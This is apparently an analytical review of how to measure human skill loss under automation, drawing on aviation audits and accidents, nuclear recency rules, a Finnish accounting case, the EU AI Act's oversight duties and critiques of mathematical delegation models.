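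The retest should also separate skill from readiness. Researchers could score people as soon as the AI is removed and again after a short warm-up on different cases. A low first score followed by a normal second one would point to a problem that people can fix within minutes, while two low scores would suggest a loss of skill. Paying for correct answers would make people less likely to give up. Timing also matters over longer periods. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people's accuracy on new items immediately after using AI fell from week to week, while their accuracy before each session's AI help showed no detectable improvement. Testing people only after they had used AI would not distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a growing after-effect of each session.

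Such a trial would have to be large. At the rate that *Procedural skill retention and decay* found for unused movement skills, accuracy would fall by about half a standard deviation in six months, though this is only a rough guide to how fast people lose skill at checking code or reading scans. If experts who supervise an AI lose half as much, researchers would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from the final test alone. About 140 would be enough with a baseline test whose scores correlate at 0.7 with the final ones, though randomising whole teams would increase the number again. The comparison group would also have to avoid AI for months, whereas Contractor and Reyes kept participants from using it for only 35 minutes, with staff watching in the room.

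## Practice records, recency rules and audits

A trial like that would need hundreds of experts and months of testing. Airlines, power plants and their regulators already keep records of landings, shifts and training sessions, and some rules set a minimum amount of practice. These records can cover a whole workforce for years, but they only show how much people practised. Their ability without the automation has to be inferred.

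### From the FAA's alert to the 2016 audit

In January 2013 the FAA sent US airlines a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. An analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA reasoned that continuous use of the autopilot and autothrottle does not reinforce manual skills, and could leave pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state. It encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to give pilots chances to fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights. The alert gave no error rates, and it does not show how large the increase was or whether lack of practice caused it.

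The FAA suggested that pilots practise hand-flying when workload is low, and outside the airspace above 29,000 feet where aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically. Airlines require pilots to use the autopilot there to keep that separation. Flight 447 was at about 35,000 feet when its pilots had to take over. Hand-flying on ordinary flights would not have given them practice in those conditions, so pilots need a simulator for that.

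In September 2013 a working group of regulators, industry representatives and researchers published a report on how crews use automated flight systems. The report linked the increase in handling errors to weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills, and recommended that the FAA set standards for practising and checking manual flight. That November the FAA issued a training rule that covered manually flown arrivals and departures, recovery from stalls, and loss of reliable airspeed, the fault that began the emergency on flight 447. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

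*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA had no way to determine how much pilots were flying by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automation 90 percent of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis had validated the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, chosen at random from 81, only two had analysed their data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot.

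We could learn little about practice from a figure of 90 percent, even if it were accurate. A pilot who hand-flies the first and last three minutes of every one-hour flight uses automation 90 percent of the time, and so does a pilot who hand-flies one whole flight in ten. Only the second pilot practises descending, slowing down and joining the approach by hand. The figure also depends on what counts as automation. The auditors classify a flight as manual even when the autothrottle and flight director are on. The pilots in Casner's and Haslbeck's raw-data tests had much less help.

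Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers admitted that the pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Pilots may therefore get little or no practice even when policy permits it.

None of the initial simulator programmes at the nine airlines specified how long pilots should spend flying by hand, and neither the airlines nor the FAA tracked which exercises pilots flew manually. The FAA required pilots to show proficiency in takeoffs, landings and abnormal events but let them use varying levels of automation, so a pass with the autopilot on partly reflected the autopilot's performance. One pilot authorised to conduct evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" when someone is grading them, to reduce the chance of an error.

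The audit is better evidence about the FAA than about airlines in general. If two of nine randomly chosen airlines analyse autopilot use, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all airlines that do so runs from about 3 to 60 percent. The sample also mixed charter operators with large passenger airlines. But the auditors could establish that the FAA lacked a method without a large sample, and the FAA's reply did not dispute that finding.

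The auditors asked the FAA for measures that airlines could use to train pilots to monitor the aircraft and evaluate how well they do it. They also asked for standards for deciding whether pilots get enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. It agreed with the recommendation on manual flying and pointed to its 2013 rule. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the additional exercises would be sufficient, and they left both recommendations open.

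### Guidance without quotas

The FAA gave airlines much fuller advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding advisory circular. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to hand-fly entire departures and arrivals at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. Pilots should practise with different combinations of aids, including with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off. The captain decides when conditions are suitable.

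The FAA also advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This caution is sensible because the simulator studies found that pilots with more recent practice tend to fly more accurately, but none of them identified how much practice is enough. An arbitrary quota could also push pilots to hand-fly in poor conditions at the end of the month. But without any number, an airline can't easily tell whether its policy is working.

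According to the FAA circular, a pilot who flies only the final approach by hand, with the aircraft already set up to land, shows some control skill but very little of the planning, energy management and communication that the whole arrival requires. The FAA also warns that familiar exercises, such as a hand-flown approach on one engine, may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. Ebbatson's pilots flew that kind of approach, which is another reason to think their results overstated their skill. The FAA suggests less predictable tests, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control.

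### What airlines report about themselves

European policy is more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised its advice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (June 2025), a bulletin that is also not binding. EASA agrees that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual skill, and encourages practice in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. But it notes that the FAA's circular allows for extensive manual flight, and wants airlines to assess carefully the conditions in which pilots may practise with passengers on board.

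EASA reports that airline policies on the use of automation vary widely across Europe. Some airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Two pilots with the same licence and number of landings may therefore have had very different amounts of manual flying practice.

An international survey gives a more favorable picture of Europe. The consultancy International Development of Technology surveyed heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale's report on the results gives both numbers). Its president, Sunjoo Advani, presented the survey in 2025. Every European airline that responded said it trained manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. Worldwide, 17 percent trained it only in simulators.

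The European result is compatible with EASA's account if the strictest airlines did not respond, or if managers counted ordinary takeoffs and landings as training. Halldale does not give the number of European respondents, so "100 percent" may mean only a handful of airlines. The respondents were also describing their own programmes, and managers who write a policy may not know how often pilots follow it.

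Thirty percent of the airlines, or about seven, admitted limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. The European airlines all claimed to have that knowledge. Advani questioned some of these claims because the airlines relied on safety departments to monitor the pilots, which he thought might be the training department's job. The survey measured how much managers believed they knew, so it is weaker evidence than the auditors' finding that only two of nine airlines had analysed autopilot use.

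Comments from the survey suggest that less experienced pilots, who most need practice, may hand-fly less than experienced ones. Many airlines discourage or prohibit hand-flying on ordinary flights. A fleet's average amount of practice could therefore look adequate even if its newest pilots never fully acquired the skill.

### Minimum practice for pilots and reactor operators

Some US regulators require recent practice rather than only encouraging it. Under a recency requirement, a licence holder must have done the task a set number of times within a recent period. Gan and Gan describe two such rules. An airline pilot may serve on a type of aircraft only after making at least three takeoffs and landings in it within the preceding 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must perform the operator's functions on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter (56 or 60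 hours) to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of those functions under supervision before returning to normal duty.

The pilot's 90-day period moves forward daily, so the three landings can never be more than 90 days old. Calendar quarters allow longer gaps. A reactor operator could work five 12-hour shifts in the first week of January and the next five in the last week of June, and would meet the minimum in both quarters despite an absence of more than five months.

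Little research supports such numbers. The 1971 retention experiment that helped guide regulators tested people after a single interval of four months, so it could not show whether pilots need three landings in 90 days or ten, or whether 60 days would be a better limit.

Pilots can also comfortably exceed the minimum number of landings and still fall short of the standard when the automation is gone. The copilots on flight 447 had made about twice as many landings in the previous three months as the US rule requires. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who were making about ten landings every 90 days, and about a quarter of them strayed outside the licensing limits on a raw-data approach.

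Gan and Gan report that, in addition to meeting the rules on time on shift, every licensed reactor operator has to pass an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary. The test and practice matter because an operator can work 60 hours without having to handle a fault. The test measures performance directly, but it measures fallback capacity only if the examiners remove the automation that operators normally use.

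The 40-hour return period would suit people who all relearn at the same speed, but the Delft participants relearned at different speeds. Supervisors could instead let people return once they meet a standard, with 40 hours as a minimum.

### Why practice hours do not measure capacity

Landings and hours measure practice, which is the inflow to the reservoir described in the first section, but they don't measure the level of skill in it. Two pilots who have each logged three landings may differ in skill because one started with more, forgets more slowly or learns more from each landing.

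The landing count is a poor measure of hand-flying practice, because a landing flown mostly on autopilot can qualify. Suppose a pilot disconnects the autopilot at 1,000 feet and descends at about 700 feet a minute. Three such landings in 90 days involve less than five minutes of hand-flying on approach. The takeoffs may add little, because the FAA normally prohibits the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff, and an airliner climbs through that height in seconds. Another pilot might hand-fly all three arrivals from cruising altitude on raw data and get well over an hour of practice in total, including at navigation. The recency record would show three landings for both pilots.

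Time on shift counts watching an automated plant and operating it by hand equally, although Bainbridge argues that watching does little to maintain the skill of operating. As a plant becomes more automated, its operators can log the same number of hours every quarter while spending less of that time operating by hand.

People with more recorded practice can be less skilled. The FAA's 2013 rule requires airlines to track remedial training for pilots who fail a check or perform poorly in training. These pilots may log more practice than their colleagues because they fly worse. A manager who compared practice hours with test results could wrongly conclude that practice was harmful.

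Recency rules still have some use. They are easy to enforce, and they stop someone who has not flown for a year from returning directly to a passenger flight. An airline that finds its pilots' hand-flying has halved also gets a warning before anyone fails a test. But to set a sound minimum, a regulator would have to establish how well people need to perform without the aid, then work out how much practice maintains that performance.

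### What flight data could add

Aircraft already record much of what the practice counts omit. The FAA and EASA both recommend that airlines analyse data from ordinary flights to check their policies on manual flying. An airline with suitable recordings could work out when the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director were on, and count the minutes a pilot flew with each combination. It could also measure how far the aircraft strayed from its intended speed and path.

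These measurements can reveal poor technique on flights that end normally. In a separate analysis of one airline outside Europe, Advani found that 25 to 30 percent of pilots used significant rudder after disconnecting the autopilot during the approach. Halldale notes that the airline had not necessarily flagged the landings as bad. A check that recorded only whether each landing was safe would have missed the habit. The analysis doesn't show that the habit was new or that automation caused it.

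Flight data would be a biased sample of a pilot's ability, because pilots choose when to hand-fly. The FAA and EASA both advise them to consider weather, traffic and workload first, so most recordings would come from easy conditions. Confident pilots may also volunteer more often. If a fleet's accuracy improved after a new policy, pilots might have become more skilled, or the weaker ones might have stopped practising.

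Monitoring can also reduce the practice it is meant to measure. Airlines in the survey reported that pilots avoid hand-flying for fear that a deviation will show up in the flight data and make them look bad. An airline could lessen this fear by keeping practice data out of disciplinary decisions and treating small deviations during hand-flying as a normal part of practice.

Even complete and honest data would come mostly from flights on which nothing failed. They could show whether a pilot holds a steady speed when flying on raw data, but seldom whether the pilot could diagnose a false airspeed reading or navigate after losing the flight management computer, the tasks on which the pilots in Casner's study made their most serious errors. Airlines would still need withdrawal tests for those skills. Flight data could help them identify pilots who have done little hand-flying or whose accuracy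 is getting worse, so they can test those pilots first.

### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on human competence but sets no practice minimum or test. Two of its articles apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. As Gan and Gan summarise them, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

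These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent when the AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks that they could manage when it is unavailable. A hospital might appoint an experienced radiologist to oversee a system that reads scans. Five years later, after reading few scans unaided, the radiologist may no longer be able to spot the system's errors. The hospital would then arguably be breaching Article 26, but without a required test, both the hospital and the regulator might be unaware of it.

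The duty concerning automation bias may not help much either, because an overseer can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. Gan and Gan cite work by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) showing that the bias affects experts too, and that training and instructions have not prevented it.

The Act reasonably sets no minimum number of hours, because it covers systems for such different kinds of work that no single minimum would suit them all. Some organisations can also stop using a faulty system and wait, as Bainbridge observed of processes that are easy to shut down. A company whose tool for sorting job applications fails can often delay its decisions for a week, but a hospital with urgent scans cannot. A regulator could therefore require regular unaided tests only for work that has to continue when the AI fails, and let each sector set its own task, standard and interval.

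## Accidents and outages as tests of human fallback

Practice records count what people did while the automation worked. When it fails, they have to do the task without it, which makes the failure an unplanned withdrawal test. They are caught by surprise, have not volunteered, and face real stakes. But nobody has chosen a standard task or a representative group, and there is rarely an earlier score for comparison.

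### Flight 447: 46 seconds to the stall warning

When ice blocked the speed probes on Air France flight 447, the crew lost the autopilot and the automatic thrust control. The flight control computers also rejected the speed measurements and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In this mode the aircraft still held its pitch almost by itself, but the pilot had to correct any roll. The aircraft rolled more than 8 degrees within two seconds.

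Small sideways movements of the stick would have levelled the wings, and a known combination of pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft level while the crew found the checklist. Instead, the copilot at the controls moved the stick almost from stop to stop and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed rapidly. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

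To judge whether another crew would have reacted the same way, the BEA compared the flight with 17 similar events. Those crews rarely called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many who heard a stall warning thought it made no sense. The investigators concluded that other crews might well ignore the first, brief warning too. They attributed the copilot's first sharp pull mainly to startle and a lack of practical training at high altitude. They found it harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, for example, or acting on his earlier wish to climb.

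The displays and warnings made the situation harder to understand. No message identified the speed fault, and one gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds. The flight director's steering bars disappeared and reappeared, at times indicating a climb. Later, when the copilot lowered the nose, the stall warning came back on, and at least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

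Training had not prepared the copilots for what happened on flight 447. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, when they were expecting the warning, and their exercise on false airspeed readings produced none of the many messages that appeared on the screen during the flight. One of them had flown the outbound leg to Rio to meet a requirement for recent flying experience.

The BEA also found that the safety rules relied on pilots recognising the signs of an approaching stall and remembering what to do, even though a pilot may come close to a stall only a few times in a career after basic training. The investigators found no convincing evidence that airline training builds and maintains those skills.

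### Asiana 214: a speed control that was no longer working

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in good visibility. Three of the 307 people on board died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot flying had switched off the automation's speed control without realising it, and the automation itself had not broken down.

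The aircraft was too high five miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot selected a different autopilot mode, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change.

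The crew now had to monitor the speed, add thrust, and abandon the landing if the approach was not stable. At 500 feet the speed was correct, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700. Under Asiana's rules the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point. They recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer could. At 1,200 feet a minute, it takes about 15 seconds to descend from 500 to 200 feet, and another 10 to reach the ground.

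Asiana told its pilots to use as much automation as possible and did not encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, and the pilot flying was experienced but lacked critical flying skills. The NTSB thought he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if his training had included more manual flying. That judgement is reasonable, but nobody had tested it by comparing pilots with more and less practice.

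### Lost skill and the other explanations

| Possible explanation | Flight 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost through disuse | No earlier score for hand-flying at altitude | Little manual flying on ordinary flights, but no earlier score |
| Skill never properly taught | No training in manual handling at high altitude | Inadequate training in visual approaches |
| Surprise | Sudden disconnection at night, in cloud | Speed fell gradually while the crew expected the autothrottle to control it |
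| Confusing equipment | No message identifying the speed fault | A mode that stopped controlling speed, poorly explained in manuals and training |
| Crew and conditions | Captain resting, unclear leadership, turbulence | Fatigue, a trainee captain, an instructor on his first supervising flight |

Both accidents are stronger evidence of a training gap than of deskilling, although people often cite them as examples of deskilling. Nobody had taught the copilots on flight 447 to fly manually at high altitude, so they could hardly have lost that skill. On Asiana 214, the pilot flying was still gaining experience as a 777 captain, so he may never have mastered a visual approach in that aircraft. The NTSB listed inadequate training in visual approaches as a contributing factor. It discussed the lack of manual flying as a safety issue but did not include it in its formal statement of the cause.

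Better displays could have helped a crew of any skill level. If the Asiana pilots had switched both flight directors off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed holding the correct approach speed.

### A company that withdrew its accounting software

A study of office workers provides better evidence about people who had a skill and lost it. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, its accountants had used a specialised program to calculate depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment and other long-term assets. Finnish companies may record different amounts of depreciation in their accounts and their tax returns, and their accountants must track the difference from year to year. The program did this automatically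 and filled in the tax forms.

In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system that left staff to do much of this work by hand. One accountant had known how to do it before the program arrived but had forgotten, which is a case of deskilling. Another in the same office had never learned because she started this kind of work after the program was in place, which is a case of never-skilling.

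The accountants also no longer knew everything the program did. When the company was choosing features for the new system, it left out a feature people had described as a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the step that allocated the depreciation differences. Nobody noticed until the balance sheet didn't match, and by then two years of allocations were missing. A withdrawal test based on the accountants' own list of tasks would have missed this step because they would not have listed it.

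The accountants recovered by studying the rules, working through problems together and writing manuals, and the company paid for courses. But they also copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, checked their calculations against its stored data and hired its maker as a consultant. If the program had failed suddenly or its supplier had gone out of business, they might have had none of that help.

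The study shows how a loss can stay hidden, but it does not measure the size of the loss. The researchers conducted 18 interviews, but only three interviewees had used both systems. They did not compare error rates or working times before, during and after the program was used. Any accountant who lost a good tool, however skilled, would have had some of the extra work. *AI Debris* cites this study to support its warning that removing a system does not restore human ability, so the warning rests partly on a very small sample.

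*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, suggests that both workers and managers may fail to acknowledge such a loss. The loss may still not be worth preventing. The accounting manager valued the knowledge his team had regained, but said that profit margins were thin and automation was the way forward. A company that can delay a depreciation calculation for a few weeks can relearn the skill or buy it when needed.

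### Losing a tool and falling below the old level

Output normally drops when people lose a useful tool, even if their skills are intact. To find out whether their ability has declined, we need to compare their performance during an outage with what they could do before they had the tool. Staffing complicates this comparison, because an organisation may have cut jobs after the tool made each person faster.

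Suppose a hospital pharmacy introduces a computer system for checking orders and later has an outage. The figures are invented, and accuracy and the mix of orders stay the same.

| Situation | Staff | Orders per person per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| With the system | 7 | 60 | 420 |
| Outage, skills intact | 7 | 40 | 280 |
| Outage, skills reduced | 7 | 34 | 238 |

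If the pharmacy's output falls from 420 to 238 orders an hour, it has lost 182, of which 140 are due to the missing tool and only 42 to reduced skill. Output is also 162 orders an hour lower than before the system was introduced, 120 because there are three fewer people and 42 because of reduced skill. Patients need all the missing orders, but retraining would recover only 42 an hour.

Hospital computer failures, interference with satellite navigation and bans on AI services can serve as natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control determine who loses the tool and when. For example, researchers can estimate how losing the tool affects output by comparing the change at affected hospitals with the change at similar hospitals whose systems kept working on the same day. This comparison can't show a decline in skill unless the researchers also have scores from before the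 tool arrived, or can find comparable people who never used it.

Researchers also need to check what people did during the outage. If one AI service is unavailable, a programmer may switch to another or, if the service was banned, get around the ban. The drop in output will then understate how much the programmer depends on AI. If the programmer postpones difficult work until the service returns, the drop may overstate that dependence. A ship's officer who loses satellite positioning may still have radar and visible landmarks, so a safe passage would not show that the officer could manage with fewer aids.

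### Why the record of failures misleads

Many successful takeovers go unrecorded, so we often know how many takeovers failed but not how many were attempted. In the first section's example, an upgrade cut automation failures from 1,000 to 100 a year and accidents from ten to five. Suppose investigators learn of every accident, but of only one in ten successful takeovers before the upgrade and half of them afterwards. The share of known takeovers that end in an accident barely changes, from about 9 percent (10 of 109) to about 10 percent (5 of roughly 52), even though the real share has increased fivefold, from 1 to 5 percent.

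There may be a problem even when an event is recorded as a success. Before flight 447 crashed, Air France, Airbus and the authorities knew that ice could block speed probes, and Air France had just begun to fit a different model. But they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no known event had involved a serious deviation from the flight path. They did not learn from the feedback they received that crews were repeatedly failing to use the procedure.

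We also cannot estimate the likelihood of an accident from the 17 earlier events. Even if they were a random sample, 17 safe outcomes would be compatible with a risk of up to about 16 percent per event. The sample was not random, because investigators could study only events that had left usable reports or data. We also cannot add flight 447 and put the risk at one in 18, because the BEA made the comparison only after that flight had crashed.

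Investigators who start from an accident also tend to find weaknesses that were just as common on flights that landed safely. Failure to use the airspeed procedure was common among the crews who survived, so it cannot by itself explain the crash. Without the comparison, investigators might have mistaken it for the main difference between this crew and the others.

Automation often fails when the work is already difficult. The weather that blocked the probes on flight 447 also brought turbulence, and the captain was on his rest break. If we compared the copilots' performance that night with their results in a calm simulator session, we would blame lost skill for some of what the weather and the captain's absence caused. If a system instead went down for maintenance on a quiet night, we could underestimate the loss of skill.

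### What a useful outage record would contain

An outage record should cover every takeover above an agreed size, including the uneventful ones. It should state which functions stopped, which continued, when the outage began and ended, and whether anyone had warning. It should also say who was available, how recently they had done the task unaided, and whether they used another tool. To separate readiness from skill, the organisation should note when people first responded and when their work became stable.

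Performance during an outage should be judged by a fixed standard. A pharmacy could count correct orders, harmful errors, needless queries and postponed orders, and sort them by difficulty. It could then compare these counts with those from normal days and with any from before the computer system. It should check the work again months later, because the Finnish accountants' missing allocations would not have shown up in the first week.

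Investigators need to know what people saw as much as what they did. The recorder on flight 447 did not store the airspeed shown to the copilot at the controls, or the position of his steering bars, so investigators had to reconstruct them in part. The BEA recommended recording both. An AI company could similarly keep the prompts, outputs and error messages that users saw just before a service failed.

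Organisations may have little incentive to keep such records once they have abandoned a system. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool because it was biased against women. *AI Debris* notes that no independently verified account shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. The paper proposes that organisations preserve records of a system's decisions when they withdraw it, and that regulators or buyers enforce this.

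Short outages may be the most useful to record, because they happen more often than disasters. A hospital that takes its system down for an hour each month could collect twelve sets of results a year. Staff would know the date and managers would probably choose a quiet hour, so the results would be better than in a real emergency. But if the time of day, workload and staffing stayed similar, the hospital could still notice a steady decline before an unplanned outage.

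## Mathematical models of skill under automation

A year of monthly outage results could show that a hospital's staff are getting worse at working without their computer system, but not how far the decline will go or whether staff would recover if they went back to working by hand. Several research groups have tried to answer such questions with mathematical models. These models can show what follows from their assumptions, but most of the assumptions are untested.

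### Two equations for skill and delegation

In *The enrichment paradox*, Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han model a population that can hand its work to an AI. They track human capability, H, and delegation, D, which is the share of tasks that people give to the AI. Both run from 0 to 1, and two equations give their rates of change over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

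In the equation for capability (H), people gain skill by learning and lose it by forgetting. They learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn slowly when they are close to mastery (1 − H) or have little skill to build on (H + ε). The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. People forget in proportion to both their skill and the share of work they delegate (D). The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

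In the equation for delegation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy the people around them, whose average level of delegation is D̄, and δ is the strength of this social pressure. The factor D(1 − D) makes delegation change slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

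The population can settle in a state where people are fully capable and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0), or in one where they delegate everything and have no skill left (H = 0, D = 1). Both states are stable when K is below 1, meaning that the population returns to them after a small disturbance.

The outcome depends on the population's starting levels of capability (H) and delegation (D). Park and colleagues set γ and δ at 0.5 in their simulations, so delegation grows whenever K − H + D is above zero. Suppose K is 0.9. If people start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2 percent of their work, the sum is −0.03, so delegation shrinks until they are doing everything themselves again. If they start at 0.8 and delegate 10 percent, the sum is 0.2, so delegation grows, people practice less, and their skill soon starts to fall.

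Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with random variation between them. When K was below 0.80, average capability ended above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They put the critical threshold for K at about 0.85, where capability fell most steeply.

### How the loss rate was fitted

If people delegate everything, the learning term disappears and skill decays exponentially, as in one of the two retention curves discussed earlier:

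H(t) = H₀ × e^(−βt)

In the Polish colonoscopy study, the unaided detection rate fell by 21 percent of its earlier value in about 12 weeks. Assuming exponential decay, the loss rate is −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 a week. This rate necessarily reproduces the 21 percent fall, because it was calculated from it. Park and colleagues repeated this calculation for three other fields.

| Field | Loss assumed | Exposure assumed | Loss rate, β |
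|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 a week |
| Satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 a month |
| Airline flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 a month |

Each field provides one data point, and the formula has one adjustable number, so the fit is perfect whatever the data. A straight line would fit all four fields as well, so the fit is not evidence for the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is guaranteed, but still argue that fitting four such different fields counts in the model's favour.

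The loss rate of 0.02 a week conflicts with a second result from the same field. At that rate, endoscopists would lose about 96 percent of their unaided ability in three years, but the Japanese centre found no decline over three years, even though it used AI in half of its rooms. The Polish centres used AI for about half of their colonoscopies once they had it. In the full equation, practice on colonoscopies without AI would slow the loss, but the fitting formula omits the effect of that practice.

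Most of the inputs do not measure lost ability either. The Turkish students had learned less mathematics rather than losing any they already had. Park and colleagues treat 38 percent as the share of ability that pilots had lost, but it is the share of pilots who failed a simulator task. They assume that nearly all the pilots would once have passed, but have no earlier scores to confirm this. Even with earlier scores, a pilot's single mistake would not correspond to a fixed percentage loss of skill.

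The 30 percent figure for navigation comes from a correlation of −0.68 among 13 Montreal drivers. A correlation can show that heavier GPS users declined more than lighter users, but not how much anyone declined, because it would be the same if every driver's loss were ten times larger.

Park and colleagues also say that the four loss rates differ by a factor of about 25, but this compares a rate per session with a rate per month. The colonoscopy rate is about 0.087 per month, or 43 times the pilots' rate.

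### Falling school scores

Park and colleagues' main empirical test uses PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022, while smartphones and the internet spread. They used internet adoption in 15 countries as a stand-in for delegation and fitted their model to 102 scores. The model explained 94.6 percent of the variation.

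Internet adoption is a poor measure of how much mathematics students leave to machines. The timing also suggests other causes, since scores fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018 and by 17 points in the next four, which included the pandemic's school closures. Park and colleagues accept that other causes are possible and that their analysis cannot establish causation.

The model's fit may be less impressive than it looks. The paper compares models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each adjustable parameter, so lower values are better. Its own model has a BIC of 521 with three parameters, compared with 541 for separate straight lines for each country (30 parameters) and 547 for exponential decay (16 parameters). But the model also needs a starting level for every country, and the paper does not explain how these were set. If they were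 estimated from the data, they should count as 15 more parameters, which would raise the model's BIC by about 69 points to about 590, the worst of the three.

### Is there a threshold?

In the equations, the fully capable state stays stable until K reaches 1, and there is no threshold at 0.85. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to chance variation, which can push individuals over the boundary between the two states before K reaches 1.

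The threshold depends on the starting population as well as on the AI. Every simulated population began with a capability of about 0.8 and about 10 percent delegation, so delegation grew from the first step whenever K was above 0.7. In a supplementary analysis, a population that began with a capability of 0.95 and 2 percent delegation stayed close to full capability for all values of K below 1. The simulations also depend on the AI's "scope", the share of tasks it can do, which does not appear in any of the printed equations, so readers can't recalculate the threshold from the paper alone.

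To decide whether real AI systems have crossed the threshold, Park and colleagues divide an AI's scores on four tests, covering knowledge, coding, medicine and law, by expert human scores. GPT-4 averages 0.86 and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, averages 0.96. If these figures could be used as K, AI systems would have crossed the threshold years ago. But a medical exam score does not measure how much of a doctor's work an AI can do, or how readily doctors will hand that work over. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from the shape of their equations.

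Other models show which assumptions produce two stable states. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi find that skill settles at a single level if people always delegate the same share of their work. A second stable state can appear when people delegate more because AI-assisted work seems to go better, and a more capable AI can then widen the range of starting points that lead to low skill. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) adds that the second state disappears if people still get enough practice while working with AI. If these models are right, an organisation that fixes a minimum share of unaided work might avoid the threshold.

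A population's average skill may also not show which way the population is heading. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy their more successful peers. In the model, two populations with the same average skill and the same rate of AI use can end in opposite states, depending on whether the experts are the ones using AI. A temporary benefit, such as a period of low prices, can also leave people relying on AI after the benefit ends, because by then they have lost the skill they would need to work without it.

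### Can people get the skill back?

Park and colleagues' equations do not support their claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. At the baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03), capability takes about 154 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.01 when people delegate everything. If the AI then disappears, capability takes about 78 units to return to 0.5. If the fall took ten years, recovery to 0.5 would therefore take about five.

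The paper's supplement gives a recovery time from zero skill of about 2,000 units, but solving the equation gives about 92. The larger figure seems to come from assuming that learning stays at its slowest speed, although it accelerates as skill returns. In the equations, the loss is hard to reverse mainly because the AI is still available, and people who have lost the skill have no reason to stop using a system that is better than they are.

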